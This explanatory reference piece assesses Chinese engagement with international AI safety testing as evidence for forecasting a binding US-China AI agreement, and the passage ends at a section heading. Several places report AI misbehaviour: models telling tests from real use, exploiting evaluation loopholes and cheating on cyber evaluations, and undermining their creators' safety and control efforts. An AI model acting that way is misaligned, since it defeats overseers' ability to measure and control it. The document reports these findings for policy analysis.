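# Chinese engagement with international AI safety testing as a signal for forecasts of a binding agreement

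## What counts as a binding AI agreement, and how could testing cooperation help predict one?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. Scientists, companies and officials from many countries also compare testing methods and write joint assessments of the risks. China takes part in some of this work but not all of it. Forecasters trying to predict whether the United States and China will accept binding rules on advanced AI have little other evidence, because governments rarely reveal their intentions before they negotiate. China's conduct in safety testing is at least partly visible. Its value as a signal depends on what the testing involves and what "binding" means.

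### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluations relevant here mainly test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for failures of human control. They focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack once. The institutes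 also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never used one to gain full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average.

These figures come from a simulated network with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route in. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Britain's AISI built a harder network, with no planted route, for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

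AISI and CAISI are both safety institutes, meaning government-backed bodies that test advanced models or develop methods for testing them, whatever their official names. AISI is a research organisation inside a British ministry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Its task is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

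The Kimi K3 test involved a Chinese model and two Western governments. Once a company releases a model to the public, foreign institutes can examine it without asking the Chinese government, so such a test is no evidence that China is willing to cooperate.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

A binding agreement is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. A political commitment is a public promise, by governments or companies, that creates no such obligations. The word "treaty" has two meanings. In international law, it covers any agreement that states intend to have international legal effect, as Kirgis explained in *International Agreements and U.S. Law* (1997). American lawyers usually reserve the word for one kind of such agreement.

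Under US law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. But most US international agreements are executive agreements, according to Mulligan (2023) in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress. Commentators put the share above 90%. An executive agreement binds the country under international law just as a treaty does, but doesn't need the two-thirds vote. The president can get the authority to make one from ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress, from an earlier treaty, or from the president's own constitutional powers. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement.

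The executive branch holds that political commitments need no vote, though Congress has long disputed how far that freedom extends. Such commitments can still carry weight, and Mulligan gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made promises about borders and human rights during the Cold War.

It is uncertain which legal path the United States would use for an AI agreement. The courts have never decided which subjects require a treaty, and the State Department weighs eight factors, including risks to the nation as a whole, past practice and Congress's preference. Past practice in arms control favours treaties. A statute also generally bars the executive from limiting American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. Congress used legislation to approve the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic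 weapons. It is debatable whether a limit on frontier models would count as a limit on armaments. If it did, a president could not make the agreement alone.

In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties and agreements with foreign states. Under Article 3 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (Lexiscn, 1990), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements". *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) confirms the legislature's role. The 1990 law (Ministry of Foreign Affairs text) also provides for lesser agreements in the name of the government or a single department, which are the nearest Chinese counterpart to an executive agreement. The law applies only to treaties, agreements and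 instruments of the same nature, so it does not cover a joint statement without legal force.

Further rules took effect on 1 January 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022). They list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee, and require officials to report any treaty that affects vital national interests, including economic and security interests, to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. An agreement that restricted advanced AI would almost certainly count as such a treaty. China would then probably make its most important decision early and in private, whereas in Washington a signed treaty could still fail in a public vote. This is one reason forecasters look for indirect signs of Chinese intentions.

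### Which agreement to forecast

A forecasting question about "a binding AI treaty" may already be settled. On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty in its field. The United States signed on the first day. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, and China was not among them (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

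Signing the convention does not bring it into force, however. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The database showed one, from the European Union. A forecasting question posed in early 2024 on whether the United States would sign a binding AI treaty would therefore have resolved "yes" within the year, while a question on whether the treaty would enter into force would still have been open in October 2026.

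Neither answer would reveal much about limits on frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exclude activities that protect their national security. With few exceptions, it does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. Article 16 calls for testing before first use, but only "where appropriate". China, which did not help draft the convention, could join only after it enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. A question about Chinese membership of some AI agreement is equally ambiguous, because the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China promotes, has had a founding agreement since July 2026.

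A useful forecast therefore has to name its parties and its subject. The target from here on is an agreement that meets all of these conditions:

- The United States and China are both parties, whoever else joins.
- It has legal force for both. A Senate treaty and an executive agreement count equally; a joint statement does not count, and neither does a signature that still awaits ratification.
- It obliges them to limit advanced AI or to meet conditions on it, for instance by testing every model above a given level of ability before release.

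Any probability for this target also needs a deadline. An agreement by 2030 is a very different proposition from one by 2050, and without a date nobody can show that a forecast was wrong.

### Two routes from testing to an agreement

Testing cooperation could be evidence that a government is already willing to accept limits on its AI industry, even if the cooperation itself changes nothing. A willing government has more reason than an unwilling one to send experts abroad, explain its test methods and let outsiders examine its models.

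Cooperation on testing could also help bring about a binding agreement. An agreement that limits models according to what they can do needs a measure of ability that both governments accept, and the results depend on how the tests are run. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. In the Kimi K3 exercise, the two institutes ran American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, because the models might otherwise have refused some of the tasks. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and report different results, so a treaty limit based on a test score would mean little until the test conditions were settled.

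The models themselves also make testing harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. Institutes that test together have to work through such problems, and treaty negotiators could then adopt their solutions.

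Each route can fail. If a government gives up little by participating, its participation is poor evidence that it would accept limits, because a government with no interest in them may join anyway to learn from others or look responsible. Shared measures will not produce an agreement if measurement was never the obstacle, since two governments with a perfect common test may both still prefer no limits.

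Testing cooperation could help bring about an agreement, or it could only be evidence that one is more likely. A forecaster who only observes can use the same calculation in both cases, since cooperation is more common before an agreement either way. The difference matters to a foundation or ministry deciding whether to pay for more cooperation. If cooperation is only evidence, paying for a meeting that would not otherwise have happened does not make an agreement more likely.

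### Updating a forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens set against the chance that it does not:

**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior is the probability a forecaster gives an event before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not.

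If the prior probability of an agreement is 10%, the odds are 1:9. If China then begins a new form of testing cooperation that is twice as probable in a world heading for an agreement as in one that is not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds become 2:9. The new probability is 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. Both the prior and the likelihood ratio are invented for this example.

Counting cases gives the same result. If 10 of 100 possible futures contain an agreement, and the cooperation occurs in 60% of those 10 and 30% of the other 90, then it occurs in 6 futures with an agreement and 27 without one. The probability of an agreement given the cooperation is therefore 6 out of 33, or 18%. If the cooperation does not occur, 67 futures remain and only 4 of them contain an agreement, so the probability falls to 6%.

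How much an event should change the forecast depends on how many times more likely it is in futures with an agreement than in those without one. If China would take part in testing in 95% of the futures with an agreement and 90% of those without one, its participation would raise a 10% forecast to only about 10.5%. Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signs, each twice as likely in futures with an agreement, would raise the forecast from 10% to about 31%, but if a single decision in Beijing produced both, the second would add little.

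### Seven degrees of engagement

Some forms of cooperation require far more of a government than others, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same likelihood ratio. The scale below, created for this reference, ranks them. Its numbers show only order, so the step from 5 to 6 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2.

1. Individuals take part privately.
2. A government nominates experts.
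3. A recognised national body speaks for the country.
4. Governments exchange test methods or warnings about incidents.
5. Institutes run tests jointly.
6. One side's evaluators get access to the other side's unreleased models.
7. Governments agree on limits and check compliance.

China reached degree 2 when it nominated a member of the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*. Most of the clear examples at higher degrees come from friendly governments. The British and Australian institutes reached degree 4 in May 2026, when they agreed to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. The Kimi K3 test was degree 5. Britain and the United States have reached degree 6. According to AISI, their institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and later that year they evaluated OpenAI's o1, an American model, before its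 deployment.

Degree 7 is close to the forecast target but not identical to it. Governments could limit their models and inspect each other under a non-binding political commitment, or they could sign a binding agreement that does not provide for inspection. Degree 6 also does not necessarily lead to degree 7. AISI describes the 2024 arrangement between Britain and the United States as covering testing, research, access to models and staff exchanges, and does not mention limits on what either country may build. But allies may feel less need than rivals to restrain each other, so their experience is an uncertain guide to what Washington and Beijing would do once they reached degree 6.

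## What part do Chinese experts play in the International AI Safety Report?

Chinese experts have worked on every edition of the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which grew out of the first AI safety summit. The Chinese government chose only one of them, Yi Zeng, whose role is to comment on drafts. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Report, picked the other regular Chinese contributors.

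### How the Report is made

Britain announced the Report in November 2023 at its Bletchley Park summit, which China attended, and commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version with 75 contributing experts, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts. Bengio's team then published two short updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

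The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim version and the first edition. Under these rules, the chair makes the final decision on the Report's scope, writers and wording, and appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nation at the Bletchley summit could nominate one member. The UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also have seats on the panel.

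The panel meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. If its members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and the chair decides if they don't find one. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The process for the 2026 edition was similar. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a consolidated draft, and the writers took up their comments "where appropriate", as Bengio and colleagues put it. The secretariat is split between Britain's AISI and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

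No government approves the Report's text, so a government with a nominee on the AI panel has not accepted anything in it. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line before they accept it.

The Report's disclaimers make the same point, and they have become more explicit. In January 2025 Bengio introduced the panel only as nominated by governments, although that edition carried a notice that it did not represent the views of any government. Since the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the list of contributors has opened with a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach".

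### The Chinese contributors

The lists of contributors show how little the Chinese group has changed.

| Role | Who chooses | Interim version, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Updates, October and November 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Governments | Yi Zeng | Yi Zeng | Panel for the 2026 edition | Yi Zeng |
| Senior advisers | The chair | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
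| Writing group | The chair | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng | No one from a Chinese institution | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Company reviewers | Not covered by the 2024 rules | None listed | Zhipu.ai | None listed | None of the 18 is Chinese |

Yi Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. He is not an official, but he is closer to the government than his title suggests, because he sits on the board of a national committee on AI governance and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Many other countries also nominated academics, including Brazil, Chile and India. The United States nominated officials. Its first nominee was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and by July 2025 Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, had replaced him, according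 to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*.

Zeng's opinions may be more informative than his post. He has told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes the speech as a hopeful sign. Beijing could presumably have nominated someone less worried about such risks. It therefore seems at least to tolerate a Chinese scientist raising them abroad, though that falls some way short of accepting limits on Chinese companies.

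Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Bengio already knew both men when he appointed them. In October 2023 the three of them and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that end in joint statements, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) recounts. Their appointment as senior advisers therefore shows that Bengio trusts them, and at most that the Chinese government lets two of the country's best-known computer scientists do this work.

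Kwan Yee Ng is from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and on cooperation between China and other countries. Writers draft the text that everyone else comments on, so Ng probably had more direct influence on the wording than Zeng did, though as one of a team of more than 30. The January 2025 edition also acknowledges Concordia AI for its comments. Leila Khalatbari, a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, helped write the interim version and the first edition but does not appear in the second.

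The only Chinese company with a listed role was Zhipu.ai, a developer of large language models, which was one of 14 industry reviewers in January 2025. The longer 2026 list includes OpenAI for the first time, and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, but no Chinese company. The acknowledgements do not explain the change. Zhipu may have declined or may not have been invited.

Reviewers comment on a draft and don't have to show anyone their models, so the loss of Zhipu as a reviewer is weak evidence about Chinese openness to testing. But it leaves a gap in the Report, because the 2026 edition discusses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI, and no Chinese developer is listed among the companies that reviewed the draft.

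### How the two governments responded

Neither the Chinese nor the American government appears to have published a response to the January 2025 edition. Ministers from Britain and the country hosting the next summit wrote the forewords, so the lack of a Chinese or American foreword is not evidence of either government's view of the report.

China remained on the report's panel for the second edition, but the United States did not. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, counted 30 countries on the panel in November 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, lists 29 as of February 2026, with only the United States missing. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why.

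The Chinese government seems to have made no official statement about the 2026 edition either. The closest is an article in the state-run China Daily, Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026), on a seminar about the Report in Washington. Xu wrote that China was among the countries that had nominated or supported the experts. She also highlighted passages that reflect well on China, such as those on its AI Safety Governance Framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Two research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary, Liu and Yuan's *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). Neither publication commits the government to anything, but the China Daily article shows that one benefit of taking part is that Chinese media can present the country's own rules as part of an international scientific consensus.

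### The UN panel

China also has two members on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and which writes an annual assessment of AI outside the military field. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies them as Song Haitao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Governments have less control over these seats than over seats on the Report's panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied through an open call, the UN Secretary-General chose 40 of them after considering governments' nominations, and no nationality may have more than two. Members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United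 States voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while China's representative asked the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". Two Americans serve on the panel despite their government's opposition, as the membership list in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* shows, so the presence of two Chinese scientists is poor evidence of what Beijing wants.

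### What a nomination costs Beijing

Zeng's seat put China at degree 2 of the seven-point scale. Yao, Zhang and Ng take part only at degree 1.

To keep its seat on the panel, China has to supply one professor, who reads drafts and attends a few meetings. It does not share test results or give anyone access to a model. Panel members are supposed to "share and promote" the findings at home, but the British notice setting this task mentions no check that they do. In return, China sees the drafts early and can correct what they say about Chinese models and regulation.

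Having a nominee on the panel carries some reputational risk for Beijing. The 2026 edition warns that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Many leading Chinese developers release their models this way. If a future government cited the Report to support restricting such models, Beijing might regret its nominee's involvement, though it could correctly reply that he gave only technical feedback.

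China would therefore have good reasons to nominate someone even if it had no interest in a binding agreement. Other countries' behaviour supports this. All 30 countries filled their seats for the first edition, including many that have no frontier developers and would give up little under an agreement. The United States also filled its seat, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon accept limits on its companies.

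Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would keep its nominee in 99% of futures with an agreement and 95% of those without one. The likelihood ratio for staying is 99/95, or about 1.04, which would raise a forecast of 10% to 10.4%. Leaving would be more informative. China would leave in 1% of futures with an agreement and 5% of those without one, a ratio of one fifth, which would lower the 10% forecast to about 2%.

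A departure would probably reveal even less than that. The United States had left the panel by February 2026, but in July its testing institute examined Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. A government can evidently dislike the Report, or international reports in general, and still want to work with others on testing. The American departure is slightly bad news for an agreement that needs both countries, but it is better evidence of how Washington views multilateral bodies than of how it views limits on AI.

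China's seat would be a stronger signal of interest in an agreement if Beijing used it differently. It could nominate a serving official from a ministry that regulates AI, which would tie the government more closely to the result. It could publicly endorse a specific finding, for example that developers may lose control of advanced systems. It could also encourage Chinese companies to share unpublished test results with the writers. Each of these steps would have drawbacks that a government uninterested in an agreement might prefer to avoid.

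The risk of double counting is high because the same people appear in several projects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research goals that draws on the Report, has a 14-member steering committee. It includes Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell, who also founded the Dialogues, and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI. A forecaster who treated the Report, the Singapore document and the Dialogues as three independent signs of Chinese interest would mostly be counting one group of colleagues who have worked together since 2023.

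## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

At five meetings since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have agreed that developers should have to show that their most capable models are safe, and that outsiders should check. The Dialogues are unofficial ("Track 2") talks, so the participants do not speak for their governments, and no government has signed any of the five statements. The scientists have presented their ideas to senior Chinese officials, but there is little evidence that they have changed official policy in China or the West.

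### Who takes part

The four founders, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell, called the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. More than 20 experts attended and some signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, now supports the series, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its partners for the 2025 Shanghai meeting were both Chinese: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

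Most signatories are academics, but a few work for AI developers. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three times. Signatories list their employers next to their names but sign as individuals.

### The first three statements

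The Oxford statement came out on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Its main demand on testing was that governments require frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their security and the safety of their models. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) also includes "red lines" that, if crossed by a system, would require its operators to shut down every copy immediately.

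In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and drew up five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
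- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The Beijing signatories said developers should have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their models would not cross these lines. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, and a country that failed it would lose access to global markets. This proposal comes closer than anything else in the five statements to degree 7 of the seven-point scale, which is agreed limits with checks on compliance.

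By the Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists had concluded that testing was not enough, because it gives only a rough understanding of a model. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, like those engineers produce in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors would get enough access to the developers' staff, systems and records to check their claims.

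The Venice signatories also asked for research into how one state could verify another's claims. They suggested outside audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept binding limits if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping to them.

### The Shanghai consensus

The fourth meeting, on deception by AI systems, ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main official AI event. The signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" and, according to IDAIS, gave several examples and case studies. They also warned that more advanced systems might deceive people and escape human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the earlier statements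 had mostly treated these dangers as future risks.

The scientists asked for more kinds of checks than before, because a deceptive model can pass a test it should fail. They said that before release, developers should have to run rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers should also monitor the model before and after deployment. *WAIC 2025* (2025), a summary on the Chinese news site NetEase, lists three further duties: third-party assessment, a means of switching the model off at any time, and disclosure of its risks.

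In Shanghai, the scientists also called on governments to agree on verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, meaning things an AI system must never do. The red lines they had discussed in Beijing were for AI development. An international body would support the Shanghai red lines. IDAIS, which organised the dialogue, describes a body that coordinates standards and verification, while NetEase describes a stronger one, a permanent global overseer. The IDAIS account is probably more reliable. The scientists' third request was for investment in systems designed to be safe from the start.

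IDAIS lists 32 signatories, 15 of them based in China. Those 15 include Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the developer Stepfun. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory are on the list, but its director, Zhou Bowen, is not, though he attended.

The most interesting signatories are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that, according to Concordia AI, has an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. Their signatures do not commit CAICT or any ministry, but the two probably would not have signed a call for compulsory checks on developers if they had expected trouble at home.

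### What London added

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders among the signatories. This time the scientists focused on the misuse of AI by people such as criminals and terrorists. They predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states.

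The text published by Tsinghua AIR asks governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for models' cyber abilities. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release while others fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The signatories wanted these rules "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The compact could be a treaty, but it could equally be domestic law, since developers would help to set the thresholds.

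For biology, the scientists proposed levels of oversight modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, under which authorities would get early access to models that might help someone make a biological weapon. They also called for compulsory international screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and said developers of open-weight models should filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of training data.

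The London statement was less ambitious than the Beijing statement about who should do the testing. It calls for each leading AI country to develop "domestic capacity" for evaluation, and the Chinese version uses *zizhu*, a word that can also mean "self-reliant". China could meet this part of the statement in full without giving foreign institutes access to its models. However, the scientists also described cross-border arrangements for sharing information on cyber threats as essential, and such arrangements would be degree 4. They may have lowered their demands to what the two governments might accept, or they may have thought that an urgent problem required measures each country could start alone.

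### Has the wording reached official texts?

The best evidence of influence would be an official document that cites one of the statements. Similar wording in a later document is much weaker evidence, because officials and scientists read the same news and may reach the same conclusion separately. Three of the scientists' demands show how hard it is to distinguish influence from independent agreement.

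The Oxford signatories asked in October 2023 for the ability to shut a system down. Chinese officials now often speak of keeping AI under human control, as they did before the Dialogues began. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In October 2023, before the Oxford statement came out, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (the Global AI Governance Initiative), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair.

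Chinese officials have since reused their own earlier text more than anyone else's. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published four months after the Beijing meeting, includes the same four qualities. In November 2025, four months after the Shanghai consensus, China submitted the 2023 initiative again as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a paper for a UN commission on science and technology.

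Two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul. They agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to acquire chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this as a plan to set red lines. The statement is the closest official match to the red lines the scientists wrote in Beijing, but China did not sign it, while the United States and Britain did. Two months is also a short time to produce a diplomatic text, and neither source traces the statement to the scientists.

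Chinese texts are vaguer. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (July 2026) urged countries to "secure the bottom line of security" but did not list abilities that no model should have.

In Venice the scientists asked states to recognise each other's safety frameworks, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan issued at WAIC in July 2025 proposed platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. The two proposals match closely, but "mutual recognition" is also a standard phrase in trade policy, and the 2026 chair's statement uses it in that sense, as a way to lower the cost of cooperation. The joint British and American pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 came a year after the Oxford statement, but nothing links it to the Dialogues.

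The 2026 chair's statement resembles the London text in places. It warns that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading companies to build in guardrails. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a similar warning on 22 June, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. Governments with such different interests most likely issued similar warnings within a month because the models had become better at hacking.

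Chinese policy also conflicts with the London statement over open-weight models, where compliance would hurt Chinese companies most. The scientists had said that delays were particularly important for these models. Three months later, in the speech printed by People's Daily (2026), Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source. The chair's statement called open source a "vital" path for AI but added that countries should pursue it responsibly.

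There are few documented cases of the dialogues' ideas reaching officials or companies. The organisers say they presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", and the Shanghai consensus to officials and company executives. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, during the Shanghai meeting. Chen sits on the Politburo, the party's top body of 24 officials, but according to Concordia AI, the official summary does not show which risks they discussed. These cases show that the ideas reached powerful people, but not that any of those people acted on them.

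### Do the meetings matter?

Supporters of the Dialogues can point to the participants. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the Report's panel, signed the first three statements, and Yao joined Hinton at the meeting with Chen. Such people can raise a proposal in private long before a ministry would mention it in public. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), argues that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts reduce misjudgement now that many official channels have weakened. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) compares the Dialogues to the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in the comparison.

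The supporters' best evidence is a shared vocabulary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, built around red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, much as the Beijing and Venice statements do. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, so the Dialogues may well have helped. But the laboratory may also have picked up ideas outside the Dialogues. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that it ran its tests with Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AISI.

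Sceptics are only half right that the same few people keep signing. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all of the first four statements, but eight of the 15 signatories based in China were new in Shanghai, including both from CAICT. Sceptics are right that the signatures do not bind any government office, and this matters more for a forecast because a government can ignore whatever its professors sign. The Dialogues therefore remain at degree 1. They are better evidence that a proposal would find informed supporters in China than that the leadership wants one.

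### The Singapore Consensus

A second group of scientists has agreed on research priorities, a less contentious subject. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as Euronews (2025) reported. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), lists research topics on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The topics include secure testing facilities and better ways to measure dangerous abilities.

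The second edition, from July 2026, included more of Chinese industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and two from CAICT, alongside staff from Britain's AISI and the leading American developers. All of them took part as individuals. No Chinese company reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so these contributions are a useful sign that Chinese developers will join some international work on testing. However, the *Singapore Consensus* describes itself as "not a policy document" and argues that sharing safety research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". If that is right, taking part is only weak evidence of willingness to accept limits.

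## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and does it test models?

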